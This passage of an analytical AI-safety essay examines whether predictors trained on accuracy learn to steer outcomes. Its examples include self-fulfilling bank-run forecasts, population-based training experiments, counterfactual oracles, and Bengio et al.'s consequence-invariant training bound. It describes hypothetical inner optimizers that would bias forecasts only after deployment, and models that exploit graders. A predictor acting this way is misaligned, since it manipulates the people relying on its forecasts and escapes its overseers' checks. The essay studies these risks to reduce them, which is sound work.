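In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. The learning algorithm optimizes only the current round's score, so the agent should learn to defect. A learner fails either test if it does worse in the current round in order to do better in later ones.

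Simple learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate results, but large populations often failed both tests. Some copies happened to make their own future easier, and the selection step duplicated them.

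Failures occurred even when selection took place after every round, so looking further ahead can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too and is already receiving the benefit. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed in three of five runs without any population, apparently for this reason. In those runs the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

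The same thing could happen with bank forecasts. Suppose ten copies of a predictor each cover a different town, and each town has one bank that reacts to forecasts as in the first table. Nine copies settle at 0.10. One starts at 0.60, causes a run and settles at 0.98. In any later year, that copy has a 98 percent chance of a loss of 0.02, while the others each have a loss of at least 0.105. If the developers replace the two worst copies with duplicates of the two best every year, alarming forecasts can spread to all ten towns in five years.

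Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommender tries to predict what each user will click. Seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and increased the total change in interests. The extra change appeared only when accuracy exceeded 60 percent. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so a test on weak systems could have been falsely reassuring.

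Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its environment easier benefits the next learner instead of itself. This reduced failures in both small tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when populations were small and selection was frequent. It did not work well for the news site.

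Swapping wouldn't solve the bank problem either, because it can remove only benefits that arrive after a copy moves to another town. The benefit of an alarming forecast comes from the event it predicts, so the copy that published the forecast gets the good score before it moves.

### What a self-model adds

A *self-model* is a system's representation of itself, its outputs and their effects. It can include several abilities that are easy to confuse. A predictor might represent the computer it runs on, for example to forecast a data center's electricity use. It might also predict its own output, such as the figure that tomorrow's newspaper will attribute to it. It can do both without choosing its output by its effects, which would mean comparing what would happen if it published 0.10 with what would happen if it published 0.98, and using that comparison to decide which to publish.

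Steering doesn't require a self-model. The agent in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It can't represent itself or anything else, yet selection made it cooperate with its future self. The training process compared the effects of moves by keeping the agents that had benefited from their own earlier ones.

In Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a company builds a machine to predict everything, and people argue over whether minimizing prediction error will lead it to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The story also compares the inside of the machine to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by making a bet come true. In both cases, competition over accuracy can favor interfering with the outcome, even if the designers only wanted forecasts.

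A self-model isn't sufficient for steering either. Suppose the predictor accurately represents the newspaper, its readers and the effect of each possible figure. It can then predict that the probability of failure will be 0.98 if the newspaper prints 0.98, and 0.10 if it prints 0.10. To choose which figure to give, it also needs a rule for ranking answers by what they lead to, and the self-model doesn't supply one. If the rule is to give the answer most likely to prove right once given, the predictor will start the run.

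Steven Byrnes raised a related concern in 2019 about systems that learn by filling in missing parts of their data. If such a system's answers get reactions, and it builds these interactions into its model of the world, its outputs can become manipulative. The concern is reasonable, but it depends on whether the system only predicts the reaction to an answer, which is one more inference, or plans by searching for an answer that will produce a favorable reaction.

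Predicting one's own output is an intermediate case. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a system trained on historical data that tries to match its answer to its world model's forecast, which itself depends on the answer. The process can settle only on a self-consistent answer, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts and how it searches. With the abrupt depositors, a first guess of 0.5 leads to 0.98. With Oesterheld and colleagues' gradual depositors, the same guess drifts down to 0.1, because it is below the dividing line of 0.6. The system can therefore have a large effect on the bank without ranking outcomes.

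A self-model lets a system find strategies faster and in new environments. Selection found the cooperative strategy only after many trials in one environment. A system that already chooses outputs by their effects, and models those effects accurately, could work out how to start a bank run in a city it has never covered. It would need to represent how readers respond to the answer, but not that the answer is its own.

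In theoretical work from 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues described agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of their environment. They showed that this self-prediction helps the agents reason about and cooperate with other agents running similar algorithms. The agents still choose actions to gain reward, so their agency doesn't come from self-prediction.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

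In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system that earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. The developers seal some answers at random and later compare them with what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this approach as predicting worlds that the oracle cannot influence. If the bank fails with probability 0.10 when no forecast appears, the best sealed answer is 0.10. The oracle can't improve its score by frightening depositors, because they never see the forecasts that are scored. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues included restricting the system to counterfactual queries among their possible safeguards.

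The method removes the reward for causing a run but doesn't prevent one. Suppose another bank is in worse shape and would fail with probability 0.60 if nobody published a forecast. The oracle correctly answers 0.60 for that case, but when the newspaper prints the figure, depositors run and the probability rises to 0.98.

An answer that people read can also affect how well the oracle scores on later answers that they don't read. If an alarming forecast this year leaves depositors nervous and makes next year's failures easier to predict, a version of the oracle that spreads alarm will score better on next year's sealed answers. Context swapping targets this delayed benefit, while sealing removes the immediate one, so a designer might want both. The towns still have to be separate, because if depositors in one town read the forecasts for another, swapping no longer isolates a learner from the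 effects of its own answers.

Sealing an answer also means that nobody can use it while it is secret. If the developers seal 1 percent of answers, they get one score per hundred questions. For a forecast about the next ten years, they have to keep the sealed answer secret for a decade.

### Treating publication as an intervention

In their 2026 version of Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues let the Predictor account for its own influence but separate the forecast from the decision to publish it. The published answer becomes a variable in the model of the world, and the Predictor must predict what would happen if someone set that variable to a given value.

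Setting a value is different from observing it. Alarming forecasts usually appear when banks are in trouble, so a reader who sees one should raise their estimate of hidden losses. But if someone decides to print an alarming figure, that decision is not evidence about existing losses. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that setting the published answer change only the Predictor's estimates of future events. They suggest teaching this with toy cases in which predictions affect outcomes. They also require that corrections from the predicted effects never flow back through the published answer into the Predictor.

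A published probability $q$ for statement $y$ in context $x$ should then satisfy

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the Predictor, $\tilde{Q}$ is the published answer, and "do" means that someone sets that answer. For the bank, both 0.10 and 0.98 satisfy the equation. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, which applies audited criteria. For example, it may select the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm, which is 0.10.

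The scaffold is then choosing an output by its effect on the world, which is a form of steering, though auditors can read the rule it follows. With one bank, the scaffold compares only two answers, but with twenty banks that each have two self-consistent answers, it must search about a million combinations for the least harmful one, which is planning in the ordinary sense. The rule must also specify whose harm counts, because a figure that keeps depositors calm protects the bank but may be worse for a depositor who would have withdrawn in time.

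If no answer is self-consistent, the scaffold may publish the one that comes closest to being so, which can lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.80 unless the published forecast reaches 0.50, in which case the regulator steps in and the probability falls to 0.05. Publishing 0.50 leaves a gap of 0.45 between the forecast and the resulting probability, while publishing 0.49 leaves a gap of 0.31. A scaffold that minimizes the gap will therefore publish 0.49, so the regulator won't step in and the probability of failure will stay at 0.80.

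The guardrail wouldn't block this answer, because it compares the predicted harm from publishing with that from withholding, and the bank fails with probability 0.80 either way. It works better against the self-fulfilling alarm. If withholding the answer leaves the risk at 0.10, publishing 0.98 raises the log-odds of failure by 6.1, and a guardrail with a threshold below 6.1 blocks the answer. But this assumes that withholding is safe. If depositors learn that the system withholds forecasts only when the news is bad, withholding one could itself start a run. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding an answer is risky need separate analysis.

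Self-consistency can also leave far more than two options. In another of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published probability of an upward move becomes the true probability as long as it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose the number is a share price, currently $100. A predictor that publishes 0.75 whenever the price is below $110 and 0.25 whenever it is above will push the price to $110 in about 20 steps on average, then hold it nearby. Every forecast is exactly right, so an accuracy check would find no errors. The log score favors confident forecasts, but it doesn't favor $110 over any other target, since 0.75 and 0.25 have the same expected loss. Something else has to determine which way the forecasts push the price. Bengio and colleagues' formal condition on training would exclude some targets of this kind, but not all.

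### No memory between queries

The Predictor is also *stateless*, meaning it keeps no memory between queries, which makes some plans harder. For example, reassuring depositors for months and then causing a panic at a chosen moment would require some way to tell which stage the plan had reached.

Statelessness doesn't help when one answer is enough to start a run. It may not help with longer campaigns either, because the state of the world can carry information from one query to the next. The predictor that pushes the share price to 110 needs no memory because each query contains the current price, just as a chess network needs only the current position. The context may also include earlier published answers, which the guardrail may need to assess their combined effect. Removing that history to prevent coordination also makes slow, cumulative harm harder to detect.

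Retraining can also make up for a predictor's lack of memory. Bengio and colleagues allow later training runs to include the consequences of published answers as ordinary observations. A new version can then learn that alarming forecasts preceded bank failures, and it can learn how much the forecasts contributed if it represents publication as an intervention. Otherwise, it may infer that the banks were weak all along and publish more alarming forecasts, as in the retraining that settled at 0.98. If the developers chose among versions by the accuracy of their published forecasts, they would repeat the selection in the ten towns. Consequence-invariant training prohibits that choice. Even a stateless predictor needs this prohibition, because the developers' records would preserve the results of past forecasts.

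## Whether training toward a posterior selects for steering

Training never reaches the exact posterior, so the network's answers are slightly wrong. Those errors could happen to steer depositors, regulators or the network's own developers. The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues (2026) concerns this possibility. They argue that networks whose errors combine into a harmful plan are extremely rare, and that nothing in training toward a posterior selects for them.

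### What consequence-invariant training rules out

Under the informal definition of consequence-invariant training, the loss, the update rule and the rule for choosing which version to keep may not reward or penalize a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. This applies to predicted and desired consequences as well as actual ones, because a system that never interacts with the world during training could still model how a biased answer would reduce its future errors. Bengio (2025) gives this reason in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. The definition does allow training to teach the predictor to forecast consequences, such as how depositors will react to a published figure.

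The formal definition uses shuffles of possible futures. A shuffle $\sigma$ exchanges possible histories of the world that have the same past, in such a way that the prior probability of every event stays the same. If a fair coin will decide something next year, one shuffle swaps heads and tails. A predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle and every question it can answer,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x).$$

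A loss is invariant if it gives $Q$ and its shuffled version the same score. A loss with a bonus for heads is not invariant, because swapping heads and tails moves the bonus to tails.

The exact posterior passes. The training data $D$ lie in the past, so a shuffle leaves them alone, and

$$P_0(\sigma y \mid \sigma x, D) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y, \sigma x, \sigma D)}{P_0(\sigma x, \sigma D)} = \frac{P_0(y, x, D)}{P_0(x, D)} = P_0(y \mid x, D).$$

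The second step holds because shuffles preserve the prior $P_0$. The proof doesn't require the posterior to be accurate.

The symmetry doesn't rule out all steering. In the share price example, the forecaster pushed the price from \$100 to \$110 and held it there. One shuffle mirrors all future prices around \$100, so an invariant predictor can't pull the price toward \$110 without an equal pull toward \$90. But it can hold the price at \$100, because mirroring leaves \$100 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave open how many harmful events have a mirror image that the predictor can be asked about.

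A larger limitation is that the requirement applies to the training process and not to each network it produces. Half-trained networks make lopsided errors, so almost none of them are invariant. Invariant training is as likely to produce a network that steers toward \$110 as one that steers toward \$90, provided the initial networks are not biased toward either amount. Both kinds of network could still be likely, and Bengio and colleagues need to count predictors to argue that neither is.

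### The bound on dangerous predictors

The designers first name a harmful event, such as a collapse of the banking system. The predictor works behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers. It counts as dangerous if using it this way raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into *loss bands*, groups with nearly the same training loss, and define two numbers:

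- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band among randomly initialized networks.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that at every step of training,

$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If in each band at most one predictor in a million is dangerous, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a thousand. This probability is an average of the bands' raised shares, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band. No raised share exceeds $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average can't either.

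The same inequality would hold for a training method that rewarded bank runs, but $C_{\text{bad}}$ would then be enormous. So the safety claim depends on both numbers being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove. They use consequence-invariance only as a reason to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$.

The argument also relies on two assumptions that are easy to miss. The first is that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, so it could pass fifty answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1. If their effects add up, those answers would together raise a risk from 1 percent to 60 percent. The second assumption is that the posterior's estimate of harm is reliable, because the definition of "dangerous" uses that estimate. If no theory in the posterior includes the possibility that alarming forecasts cause bank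 runs, a predictor whose forecasts cause them counts as safe.

### How rare dangerous predictors are

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues consider a predictor that supervises a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio's talk gives a similar example from Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, a random player finds a winning line with probability $10^{-200}$.

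However, programs that learn Go by playing routinely find winning strategies, because the results of their games guide the search. The rarity of steering therefore protects us only if training doesn't guide the search toward it in the same way.

The assumption that errors are independent is the weaker part of the chatbot calculation, and Bengio and colleagues offer the number only as an illustration. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattering a distressed user is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a thousand held that belief, about one in a thousand would make all 10,000 errors. Networks reuse what they learn across many inputs, so it is normal for their errors to share a cause.

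An appendix replaces independence with geometry. In its simplest case, a predictor's errors form an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension per query. All arrows in a band have the same length, and every direction is equally likely. A predictor is dangerous if too much of the arrow's squared length falls in the dimensions that matter for the harm. With $m$ such dimensions out of $d$ and a danger threshold of $v$, the appendix bounds the dangerous share by

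$$\exp\!\Big[-\tfrac{d}{2}\, D\big(v \,\|\, \tfrac{m}{d}\big)\Big], \qquad D(a \,\|\, b) = a \log\tfrac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\tfrac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

With 10 harm-relevant dimensions out of 10,000, the average share is 0.001. For a threshold of 0.01, ten times that average, $D = 0.01 \log 10 + 0.99 \log (0.99/0.999) \approx 0.01407$. Multiplying by 5,000 gives 70.3, so the formula's upper bound on the dangerous share is about $e^{-70.3}$, or $3 \times 10^{-31}$.

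That figure is too small because the formula has the two arguments of $D$ in the wrong order. The share of squared length in the ten dimensions follows a Beta(5, 4995) distribution. The probability that it exceeds 0.01 is exactly the probability of four or fewer successes in 4,999 trials with a success rate of 0.01, which is about $4 \times 10^{-17}$, or $e^{-37.7}$. With the arguments in the correct order, the exponent is 33.7 and the formula gives a valid bound of $2 \times 10^{-15}$. Dangerous predictors are still very rare in this idealized case, and the main theorem doesn't depend on the formula, but the margin for error, measured by the exponent, is only half as large.

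Bengio and colleagues expect the real number of dimensions to be astronomically larger. Whether that helps depends on the threshold for danger. If danger always requires 1 percent of the total squared error, increasing the number of dimensions to a million raises the corrected exponent from 34 to almost 5,000. If danger instead requires ten answers that are each wrong by a fixed amount, and the loss is an average over all queries, adding queries lowers the required share and the average share in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at ten times the average and the exponent stays at about 34.

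### What training could give away

Gradients, remaining errors and the curvature of the loss influence which network in a band training produces, so the selection isn't random. Any of these influences could happen to be correlated with danger. Bengio and colleagues therefore multiply the dangerous share by $e^{K}$, the largest factor by which such a feature raises it.

With the paper's exponent of 70.3, a feature with $K = 70$ would leave a bound of about 0.7, which is too high to be useful. With the corrected exponent, $K = 34$ is enough to make the bound that weak. That corresponds to about 49 bits of information about which networks are dangerous. A training run takes in far more than that, since even a thousand yes-or-no outcomes can carry a thousand bits. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on how many of those bits concern the errors that would serve the harm.

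Consequence-invariance is a good reason to expect few, because nothing in the training signal labels those errors. Bengio and colleagues expect $K$ to grow with the number of harm-relevant dimensions, not the total number. But in the example, 3.4 nats for each of the ten dimensions would use up the whole margin, so the argument needs an estimate of $K$ itself as well as its growth rate.

Bengio and colleagues suggest two tests but report no experiments of either kind. Researchers could compare networks with similar losses and check whether gradients or curvature predict some stand-in for danger. They could also search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

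The nearest evidence comes from small experiments by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. Simple learners almost never steered until the researchers added selection among copies, which supports the view that removing selection by consequences matters. The experiments don't show how common steering is among large networks with low loss.

### Inner optimizers and cheap errors

One objection is that a network could run its own search for ways to make its predictions come true and still score just as well on fixed data as a network that only predicts. It cannot influence the answers in fixed data, so the two networks would behave differently only after deployment.

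In a forum debate about this scenario, one participant replied that training would remove such a search, because biasing a prediction for strategic reasons would make it worse and no reward would make up for the loss. This is right about errors made during training, but a network that doesn't bias its predictions until deployment makes no such errors in training. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argues more generally that researchers don't know how to rule out misaligned inner optimizers, and that ruling out particular ways they might arise isn't enough.

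Bengio and colleagues reply that their theorem counts all dangerous predictors, whatever makes them dangerous. They argue that an inner optimizer would have to appear in the system's written explanations or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare. This describes the theorem fairly but doesn't answer the objection's main point. An inner optimizer could be a compact mechanism that generates thousands of coordinated errors, and the geometric case, in which every direction is equally likely, doesn't describe such a mechanism.

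Dangerous errors may also add very little to the training loss. Bengio and colleagues require safety-related queries to have a minimum weight in the loss. Suppose that weight is 1 percent, spread evenly over a billion queries. If a predictor answers 0.035 where the posterior is 0.50, it adds about one nat to the loss on that query. The same error on 10,000 of these queries raises the average loss by only $10^{-7}$ nats, which would be undetectable in training.

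The reply is that many other patterns of error raise the loss just as little, and nearly all of them are harmless. However, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie along flat directions of the loss, where networks can vary a lot with little increase in loss. In the example, if flat directions raised the typical share of harm-relevant error from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, as though there were 50 relevant dimensions instead of 10, the corrected bound would rise from $2 \times 10^{-15}$ to about one in 2,300.

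### Contextualization and approximation

The argument also depends on *contextualization*, the step that separates claims from facts in the training data. Without it, a network trained on human text learns to imitate people who want things, such as a bank's press officer who wants to keep depositors calm. Consequence-invariance doesn't prevent this, because the data already contains text written to steer outcomes.

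No one has built this step. Bengio and colleagues specify that only direct measurements, computed results and proofs may appear as facts, and that everything else must be recorded as someone's claim. They expect the network to learn what "the bank is sound" means as a fact, because one fact about the bank can explain many separate statements about it. When asked at his talk which part of the program might be hardest, Bengio named this step. He said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of the unobserved statements would drift. Researchers could look for drift early by fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data, although the final design is meant to be trained from scratch.

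A separate objection is that the network only approximates the posterior. Bengio and colleagues answer that too little computation makes answers worse without rewarding the network for steering, and that the guardrail can allow a margin for error. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about hidden goals. But their theorem doesn't cover uncoordinated mistakes that serve no goal, and a predictor that gets bank runs wrong for lack of computation could do as much damage as one that steers.

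### Scaffolds added later

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects to the Scientist AI program on the grounds that even a perfect theorem about training would not stop users from building an agent around the predictor. The design restricts two pillars of agency, affordances and goals, but a scaffold can supply both. The predictor's lack of goals therefore lasts only as long as nobody adds such a scaffold, and preventing this is a matter of governance that no result about the training objective can settle.

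Bengio and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to agency that arises inside the predictor. A defender of the program argued in an online discussion that the limited claim is still valuable, because acting on a predictor's answers doesn't give the predictor a goal. The defender also accepted that a scaffold with a feedback loop could produce dangerous agency as easily as long-horizon reinforcement learning can.

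A scaffold can also bring back the selection that training excluded. If a bank tries twenty prompts and keeps the one whose forecasts were followed by the highest profits, it has selected answers for their consequences without changing the model's weights. The requirement that scaffolds choose by audited criteria would forbid this, but only for people who adopt it.

### A spectrum of training signals

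The defender also proposed a broader way to compare training methods. On this view, training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, measures them over a long time, links the system tightly to the world, and has the system's actions affect the outcome through a large part of the world. At the high-risk end is a system trained on a company's share price, acting many times a second for years. Today's reinforcement learning of language models is lower on the scale, with shorter tasks and looser links to the world. At the low-risk end, the score depends directly on the output and not on anything the output causes.

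A training signal's position on this spectrum isn't conclusive evidence of whether training will produce an agent. Training a network to copy the outputs of a share-price maximizer would use a signal from the safe end but could still produce an agent. The defender regarded such cases as unrepresentative.

Another participant pointed out that if agency is useful, less agentic methods may need more computation to reach the same ability, and more computation may itself produce more agency. A company that has to reach a given level of ability could then end up with as much agency from a less agentic method as from a more agentic one. As an extreme case, the participant mentioned drawing a network's weights at random until the loss happens to be low, and doubted that anyone would consider this safer than ordinary training.

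$R_{\text{shell}}$ describes exactly this extreme case, where networks are drawn at random and kept only if their loss falls in the band. Dangerous networks make up the same share of those kept as of the whole loss band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny, random drawing is safe however much computation it wastes, so anyone who thinks it is unsafe must think that dangerous networks are fairly common among those with low loss.

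Bengio doesn't expect to need much more computation. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the approach changes only the training objective and how the data is processed. The paper likewise argues that using the same architecture, data and computation should preserve the abilities of a standard language model, but treats this as an untested engineering requirement.

### Reinforcement learning on resolved questions

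Recent work on forecasting separates whether a score uses real outcomes from whether the system can influence them, which the spectrum tends to combine. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 5,120 questions about news events that had already happened. The model received only articles from before a cutoff date, reasoned about the question and gave a probability. Its reward was the log score against the actual outcome, which a separate, frozen model determined from later articles without access to the forecast.

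The method is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which many discussions of AI risk treat as the typical way to produce an agent. But the forecasts are scored on past questions, so they can't influence the outcomes. An alarming forecast about a bank, for example, can't change whether the bank had a run last year. The score therefore meets the informal requirement for consequence-invariant training, as long as the developers also choose among versions by their scores on past questions.

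On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training reduced the model's average squared error from 0.247 to 0.179, below the 0.211 of an untrained model seven times its size. This is some evidence against the worry about computation, at least for forecasting, because training on a signal that does not reward steering improved accuracy more than using a much larger network did.

The model can also learn to gather evidence under this kind of score. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search an archive of dated news, read articles and report probabilities at several dates before each event. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let its model search the web during training, with filters meant to hide anything published after the cutoff. Both models choose actions for their results, but they earn reward for better forecasts of events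 that have already happened.

Live training uses almost the same code, but it can let a forecast affect its own score. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect forecasts every evening, look up the outcomes the next evening and update the model. A forecast of the temperature in Dallas can't affect its own score, but a forecast about a bank could if enough depositors acted on it. Nobody can leak the answer to a live question. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that the answer to a resolved question may already be in the model's training data. Developers who move to live questions to prevent leaks should therefore check whether anyone acts on the forecasts.

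Grading the reasoning instead of the outcome can also give a model something to influence, because the grader reads the model's answer. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes outcome rewards as delayed and noisy, since a lucky guess can score higher than a careful forecast, and reviews written grading criteria as an alternative. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used one language model to judge free-form answers in training and a different one in evaluation, to make sure that the forecaster hadn't learned to exploit the first judge.

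| Training method | What sets the score | Can an answer improve its score by influencing something? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on fixed data | Recorded data | No |
| Reinforcement learning on resolved questions | Past outcomes | No |
| Reinforcement learning with a model as grader | The grader's opinion | Yes, by persuading the grader |
| Reinforcement learning on live questions | Tomorrow's outcomes | Yes, if people act on the forecasts |
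| Supervised learning, keeping the version whose published forecasts did best | Outcomes after publication | Yes, if people act on the forecasts |

The last column depends on whether the answer can affect the score, either through the world or through a grader. The name of the algorithm doesn't predict it, since supervised learning and reinforcement learning each appear on both sides.

A score without such a path can still train a distorted predictor. A common form of reinforcement learning samples several forecasts for the same question and rewards those that beat the group's average. The standard version also divides the rewards by their spread. Ye and colleagues show that this division shifts the probability the model learns to report. If the true probability of failure is 0.30, and scores vary twice as much when the bank fails as when it survives, training pushes the model's forecast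 toward $0.15/(0.15 + 0.70)$, or about 0.18. This bias against predicting failure is an unintended effect of an apparently neutral step, and leaving out the division removes it.

How training approaches the posterior matters as well as the posterior itself. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model with five proper scoring rules. After 200 steps, the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies ranged from 0.043 to 0.095 across the rules, although the main comparison used only one run per rule. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that repeated passes over the same outcomes can push forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent. Although these errors aren't steering, they show that we can infer little from a loss's minimum about the networks that training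 produces on the way there, and the theorem is about those networks.

Resolved questions also can't show how a model will behave once its forecasts can affect outcomes. In training, the model can't influence the outcome, so "report what the evidence supports" and "make the forecast match the outcome" earn the same reward. The two goals can lead to different forecasts when a newspaper prints the answer and readers act on it. *Future-as-Label* leaves such feedback loops to future work. A direct test would place a trained forecaster in a simulated town where depositors read its figures. Researchers would tell the forecaster how depositors react and see whether it prefers the self-fulfilling 0.98 to the equally consistent 0.10.
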